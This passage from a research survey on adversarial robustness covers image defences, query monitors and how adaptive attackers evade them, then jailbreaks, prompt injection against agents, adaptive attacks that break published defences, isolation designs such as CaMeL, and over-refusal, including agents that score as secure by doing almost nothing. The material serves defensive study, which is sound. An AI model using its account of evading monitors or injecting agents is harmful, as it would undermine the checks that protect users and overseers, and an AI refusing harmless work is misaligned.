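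The network is still interesting because training it took about 1/358 of the computation used to train the leading model, and even 60% robust accuracy would be remarkable with so little computation. But nobody should treat it as a new record until someone has designed an attack for it.

### Certified models and planted examples

An attack that misses adversarial examples can't inflate a network's certified accuracy. RobustBench includes a certified CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved accuracy. The last two figures differ by less than half a point, so the network's true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy under attack and places this one 92nd out of 99. Ranking by proved accuracy would put it above the leader, whose entry has no proof. However, a proof doesn't help if the perturbation ball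 is badly chosen. The certified MNIST network kept its original answers on altered digits that people had relabelled.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for weaknesses that an average over test images can hide. They borrow the idea of canaries, examples planted in the training data, from audits of privacy. The audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference network, and pick the training images that a small change seems most likely to push into another class.
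2. Give each of them the reference network's second choice as its label, so that a cat might become a "dog", and leave the picture unchanged.
3. Train the defended network on the altered data, and keep only the canaries whose wrong label it has learned.
4. Attack those canaries within the usual budget, and count how often the network returns to the original label.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 1% of the training images turned into canaries. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified images.

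| Training | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attacks that succeed | Wrong labels learned | Canaries returned to original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.3% | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 52.7% | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

TRADES ranks last on the standard measures and first on the canaries. The target changes here too, because the usual formula averages over ordinary images and the audit uses images chosen to be hard, so the 91.1% doesn't mean that the 36.8% was wrong.

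An attack on a mislabelled canary pushes the network back to the correct answer, so a network that resists is keeping a wrong label. Jung and Szyller nevertheless treat an easily reversed canary as a weakness. TRADES learned nearly all the wrong labels, so its canaries may be harder to reverse because it memorised them more thoroughly. The audit is more convincing as evidence that vulnerability varies greatly between images than as a way to rank defences. It also relies on PGD, so a defence that obstructs gradients could pass it.

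The certified defences passed in a stricter sense, because no attack changed an answer inside a certified radius in tests of randomised smoothing and of a network trained for certification. The certified radii were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images, averaging 0.061 and 0.449 respectively under smoothing.

### Detectors that may decline to answer

A detector can reject an input as well as label it. Under the usual definition, it is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every permitted change, either gives the right label or rejects the input. This target is more lenient than robust classification, and for years researchers assumed it was much easier to meet. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten such detectors.

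Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explained why such results should be treated with suspicion. He proved that anyone can turn a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved an image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. The classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input the detector accepts and returns that input's label.

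The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, x') \;\leq\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\leq\; \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust up to $\epsilon$, so it must give $x'$ the right label.

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector for distance $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input within $\epsilon/2$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the perturbation budget a defence can handle, but this detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust.

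Neither construction is practical, because searching a ball exhaustively takes far too long, but Tramèr uses them to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The most robust known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence, mostly because the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Unlimited computation might make such classifiers possible, but Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computation, seems to hold robust classifiers back, and his construction needs no extra data.

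Certified models fit the theory well. The best certified detector in his comparison reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255. A detector that withstands perturbations twice as large as a classifier does may therefore owe its whole advantage to the more lenient target. Allowing a model to reject inputs is reasonable for an upload filter, which can send rejected pictures to a person. It is less reasonable for a car, because an attacker who can make the car's camera reject every frame has already done harm.

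Rejecting inputs can also provide a guarantee without restricting the attacker to a perturbation ball. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow any inputs from the attacker and judge each answer by the input's true label. They point out that an attacker who finds one error can submit the same input a thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the defender has to examine a whole batch.

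The Rejectron method first trains a classifier $h$ on labelled data. When a batch of unlabelled inputs arrives, it looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training data but often disagrees with it on the batch. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats until it finds no more such classifiers. If an attacker has filled the batch with copies of one input that $h$ misclassifies, Rejectron can reject them by finding a classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training data but labels that input correctly.

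The share of wrong answers and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are both at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of rules and $n$ is both the number of training examples and the number of inputs in the batch. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, that is 1%. Learning without an attacker would achieve about $d/n$, or 0.01%, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate is unavoidable here.

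This comes closer than any other guarantee in the field to accuracy against an unrestricted attacker, but it has strict conditions. The main result assumes that the true rule belongs to the class, and for large networks $d$ is usually so big that the bound is useless. The method may reject any number of the attacker's inputs, and if real inputs drift away from the training data, it may reject most of those too. It also needs the whole batch before it can answer, though a platform could run it each night and remove pictures afterwards. The follow-up *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations but may at least abstain on perturbed inputs.

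### Monitoring repeated queries

An attacker who can't see inside a model usually has to submit many similar inputs to find one that works. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a record of past queries and raising an alarm when new ones are too similar to earlier ones. Blacklight, a later monitor, turns overlapping pieces of each input into short codes and compares them with the codes of all earlier inputs.

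A monitor doesn't change the model's answers, so an undefended network with a monitor still has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 if the attacker has a copy of the model. The same system can look excellent under a threat model that limits the attacker to queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that, in its tests, the monitor Blacklight caught one existing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. For malware, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that a query attack evaded undefended detectors over 70% of the time on average and earlier monitors over 60% of the time in most cases. The rate peaked at about 18% against the paper's own monitor, which combines several kinds of analysis.

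These scores depend on whether the attacker adapts. In the 2026 paper on hard-label attacks, queries with added randomness evaded Blacklight. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found four monitors, including Blacklight, highly vulnerable to attacks that adjust their queries to avoid near-duplicates. These attackers used only queries, and monitors are supposed to stop such attackers, so the earlier scores overstated how well the monitors met their stated target.

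A stricter monitor raises more false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera, which are harmless but may be flagged because they are nearly identical. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of monitors can detect at a given rate of false alarms.

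Under this threat model, obstructing the attack can be a legitimate aim. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that deliberately distorts what an attacker can infer from the model's scores. It reports lower attack success in every test, no loss of clean accuracy and about 15% more computing time per input. Athalye and colleagues' objection would apply if the attacker had full access, but misleading an attacker who has only the scores is a real defence, at least until the attacker uses their own network to build an attack and submits the result once.

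### Defences compared by target

The figures below come from different models and datasets, so they give only a rough idea of how each defence fares.

| Defence | Small changes, informed attacker | Random or natural changes | Attacker with limited knowledge or queries | Larger or unfamiliar changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Best measured result: 73.7% at 8/255 | Some benefit: 82.8% on corruptions | At least as good as against an informed attacker | Often poor: 4.4% under L1 for one L-infinity network tested by Scionis and colleagues |
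| Certified training | Proved but low: 32.2% at 8/255 | Held back by low clean accuracy, 44.7% | Same guarantee | No guarantee |
| Purification | Moderate: 45.8% for DiffPure | Not established | 40.0% for JPEG while the attacker doesn't know of it | 0.0% under DiffBreak |
| Detection with abstention | 37% correct or rejected at 8/255, certified | May reject harmless but unusual inputs | Good against fixed attacks, often poor against adaptive ones | Guarantee for simple rules, with no limit on rejections |
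| Query monitoring | No protection | No benefit | Good against known attacks, poor against attackers who vary their queries | Misses attacks that need only one try |
| Data augmentation | Little or none: 0% for one network trained on random changes | Best result: 92.8% on corruptions | Poor if the attacker can search | Helps when the change resembles those used in training |

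## Language models and agents, where no norm marks harmless changes

Attackers of language models try to change what the model says or does, rather than make it assign a wrong label. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a reply that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are language models connected to tools that send messages, make payments or run code. Neither kind of attacker has to keep the text close to a harmless original, and no measure of distance between texts would define "close".

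### Why the ball does not carry over

The most obvious way to measure the distance between two texts is to count the words that differ. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but call for opposite actions. "Please settle what we owe the supplier" shares only one word with the first request but means much the same. Even a one-word limit can therefore allow a change of meaning, while a far larger limit still excludes harmless rewordings. Pixel distances have both faults too, but a small enough limit on pixel changes does prevent them from altering what an image shows.

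*MixAT* (2025), a training method for language models, distinguishes three ways an attacker can change a prompt: rewording it, adding tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), or altering the numbers with which the model represents each token. Identifying a rewording requires a judgement about meaning. The size of the other two changes can be measured exactly, and researchers have based a robustness target on each.

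Jailbreaks also remove the original reason for restricting attacks to a norm ball, because a forbidden reply is wrong whatever the prompt was. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right answer for a picture depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak attacker can write the whole input, like the least restricted of Gilmer and colleagues' five kinds of attacker.

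### A ball around word representations

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put a ball around each embedding. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the permitted changes are

$$S(x) = \{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

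where $\delta_i$ is added to the embedding of token $i$. The budget $\epsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding.

Training starts from a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. An attack finds the change $\delta$ in the ball that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely, and training then minimises

$$-\log f(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log f(y_u \mid x_u)$$

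where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The last term uses an ordinary request $x_u$ with a helpful reply $y_u$, so that the model stays useful.

No user can submit most points in this ball, because real tokens have fixed embeddings and a ball this small probably contains no other token. The ball is a training device rather than a threat model, so the training should be judged by how well it protects against attacks written in words. A widely used automated jailbreak attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests against a model trained this way, compared with 40% for a model trained with an earlier method that searched for actual tokens. The earlier method also needed 299 times as much computation. Across a few versions of one model, resistance to embedding changes correlated almost perfectly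 with resistance to an attack that adds tokens.

These tests used only 40 harmful requests, and the same jailbreak attack still succeeded often against two of the five models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the transfer. It proves a bound on the error of a simplified kind of network under attacks in the original input space. The bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows.

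### Certificates for added words

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful. They aim for a harmful prompt to still count as harmful after an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens. In the simplest case, where the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the procedure removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $d$. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

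The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt. The procedure therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter classifies the original as harmful. This makes certified accuracy equal to the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which was 92% with a language model as the filter and 100% with a smaller classifier trained for the task.

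Unlike certified accuracy for images, this figure does not fall as the budget grows, but a larger budget requires more checks, and each one is another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 10% of harmless prompts and 201 checks would reject 63%. Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, and with $d = 20$ the language-model filter wrongly rejected only 3% of harmless prompts. Computation is a more serious limit if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, because there are over ten billion ways to remove ten tokens from a prompt of 50.

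The certificate doesn't cover rewording, or harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise. It also rests on the assumption that adding words can't make a harmful request harmless. Anyone would answer "List ways to poison my neighbour's dog" if it ended with "by accident, so that I can avoid them", but if the filter flags the shorter version, the procedure has to reject both. The certified MNIST network has the same fault, since its label stays the same after the input's meaning has changed.

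### Counting violations within a budget

A more direct target drops distance altogether and limits the attacker's effort. Someone writes down a policy, such as "never send the user's files to a stranger", and testers estimate

$$v_k = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_k} \Pr[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts breaks the policy}]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_k$ contains the strategies open to an attacker who has $k$ attempts. Testers can report only the best strategy they found, so the true rate may be higher.

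A violation rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat cited figures from Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the AI company released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, one injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

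The rate for one attempt also doesn't determine the rate for 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% after eight attempts. Some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others, or repeated attempts must tend to fail for the same reasons.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a violation. A program can easily detect a forbidden payment to a stranger by checking the account. Violations are harder to identify when the policy forbids "harmful" text, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite findings that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

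### Fixed and adaptive attackers

As with image defences, measured robustness falls sharply when the attacker adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks fitted to each defence and given plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

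Two defences that mark or repeat the user's instructions let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but over 95% of adaptive attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks evaded three of four detectors over 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a secret check. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the check and 95% of the time when they knew, so secrecy had contributed little.

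In a competition with over 500 participants, the human attackers together beat every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. But for images, a program such as PGD finds errors more reliably than any person. A low success rate for an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than for an image classifier.

Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how much effort each attack took, so a defender can't use their results to judge whether a particular attacker would bother. They accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against agents, shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Of three defences it added to its main tests, only MetaSecAlign measurably improved security, though it had failed 96% of the time against adaptive attacks.

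Newer models resist attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the attacks that succeeded adjusted to the model's replies.

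*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later Anthropic model, Opus 5, did better still. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a general injection test the success rate after 15 attempts fell to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is rapid progress, but an attacker who can send emails for free can make many more than 15 attempts.

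### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Another approach accepts that the model may be fooled and limits the consequences. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, write that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "*impossible* for that input to trigger any consequential actions". In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant commits to opening it and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email.

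CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends this idea. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted data. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any step that breaks a security policy.

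In its strictest form, the target is an exact condition. Let $q$ be the user's request, $z$ the untrusted text the agent reads, and $T(q, z)$ the consequential tools it uses, in order. Then

$$T(q, z) = T(q, z') \quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

This is also a form of invariance, but it covers every text an attacker could write, not just small perturbations. It has the same weakness, because an agent that satisfies the condition can't always take the right action when that action depends on the untrusted text. For example, a user who says "pay the bill in this file" wants the file to influence what the agent does.

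Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured this drawback with FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted data from the planning model. If the model reads hidden data anyway, FIDES treats everything it does next as untrusted, and the policy blocks risky actions. On *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none once software enforced the policies. The table shows the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

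| Setting | Tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, an agent limited to tasks whose steps don't depend on the data would complete 56.2% of all tasks. FIDES came close to that, so most of its loss there comes from the target itself. In travel, only a tenth of the tasks have steps that depend on the data, and most of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with hidden data. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

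The drawback is greater with weaker models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested five such designs on 15 open models, most small enough to run on a personal computer.

| Design | What the software enforces | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.7% |
| Progent | Permissions written by the model | 43.8% | 4.9% |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls written by the model | 40.1% | 3.1% |
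| DRIFT | A plan and checklist written by the model | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | Fixed policies on a program written by the model | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| CapLite | Fixed rules derived from the tools' descriptions | 28.1% | 0% |

A model's mistakes let attacks through when it writes its own permissions, and make the task fail when it writes a program. With one model, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of cases. CapLite avoids both problems by allowing an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail. None of 13,935 attack attempts succeeded. The attacks were fixed, but the rules hold whatever instructions the model follows, so a cleverer injection shouldn't break them. The rules don't protect the wording of messages or of the agent's final answer.

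Other tests differ on how much defenses interfere with ordinary tasks. In *LivePI* (2026), seven custom rules added to a product's built-in policies cut attack success to 0%, with little effect on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. The rules covered risks specific to that test, such as access to a crypto wallet, so an operator with different tools would need different rules. *INFUSE* found no clear security gain from adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL, and the adapted Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of four models. These adaptations worked at the level of shell commands, so the results may not apply to the original designs.

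Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, suspect that benchmarks understate how many tasks an agent loses when its plan and permissions are fixed in advance. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise either one partway through. Real work often requires such revisions. Someone fixing a broken program, for example, can't say in advance which files they will need to open. Xiang and colleagues would let a model approve revisions, but only if it sees a narrow, structured description of the change instead of raw text that an attacker may have written. This would recover some of the lost tasks but give up part of the security guarantee.

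### Refusing too much

A language model that refuses every request never breaks a policy, so it would score perfectly on any test that counts only violations. It is the counterpart of an image classifier that gives the same answer for every input. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is excessive invariance in text, because the model keeps refusing after the request has changed from harmful to harmless.

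Xhonneux and colleagues found this in the model trained with the earlier token-based method. It refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. Standard knowledge tests had not revealed the problem because testers ran them without the chat format that users see. The model was also too sensitive, since adding a polite phrase reversed its answer without changing the meaning of the request.

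In agents, the effect appears as unfinished tasks. In tests reported in *AgentVisor* (2026), one injection detector blocked so much legitimate activity that the agent completed only about 15% of its tasks under attack. With another detector, the agent completed almost none in a test where the injection came through the user's own prompt. Xu and colleagues found that some agents got perfect security scores because they did almost nothing. With DRIFT, no attack succeeded on four of the 15 models, but those agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack.

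Recent models can err in the other direction. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but mishandled single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. One overall safety score would hide this trade-off, so testers need to report both kinds of error.

### Simpler objectives

Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder at every stage. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and nothing limits what an attacker may type. Searching for the worst input is difficult because text is discrete, which makes gradients a poor guide. Companies also update their models without notice, so results are hard to repeat. Researchers haven't solved the well-defined problem of small pixel changes after a decade of work, and Rando and colleagues fear another decade without meaningful progress on a much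 vaguer one.

Schwinn and colleagues propose that some research should return to problems with clear answers. A benchmark could test whether an attacker can make a model write a slur, which a simple program can detect, rather than testing for harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden phrase, which makes success easy to check. When an attack on an ordinary language model fails, researchers can't tell whether the model is strong or the attack is weak. With the hidden phrase, they know that a successful input exists, so they can again use a check from image research, that an attack with an unlimited budget must succeed.

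Proponents of the hidden-key test acknowledge the main objection to it, which is that simple tests can drift away from real threats, as the test of small pixel changes did. A model that guards a key perfectly may still leak a user's emails. The test is good for comparing attack methods but poor for deciding whether an agent is safe to use.

Comparing text with images also makes the image problem look tidier than it was. Rando and colleagues themselves discuss the view that the norm was always a simplified proxy, and that the field now looks harder because it has begun to face real security problems. The evidence on relabelled images supports this view. Copying the original label made scoring automatic for images, as it can't for text. But people still had to judge which changes to an image were harmless, just as they have to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

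Searching for the worst input is harder for text than for images, but a robustness target can still be exact without a norm. For example, software can guarantee that no email will cause an agent to pay a stranger, without measuring how far any email is from a harmless one.
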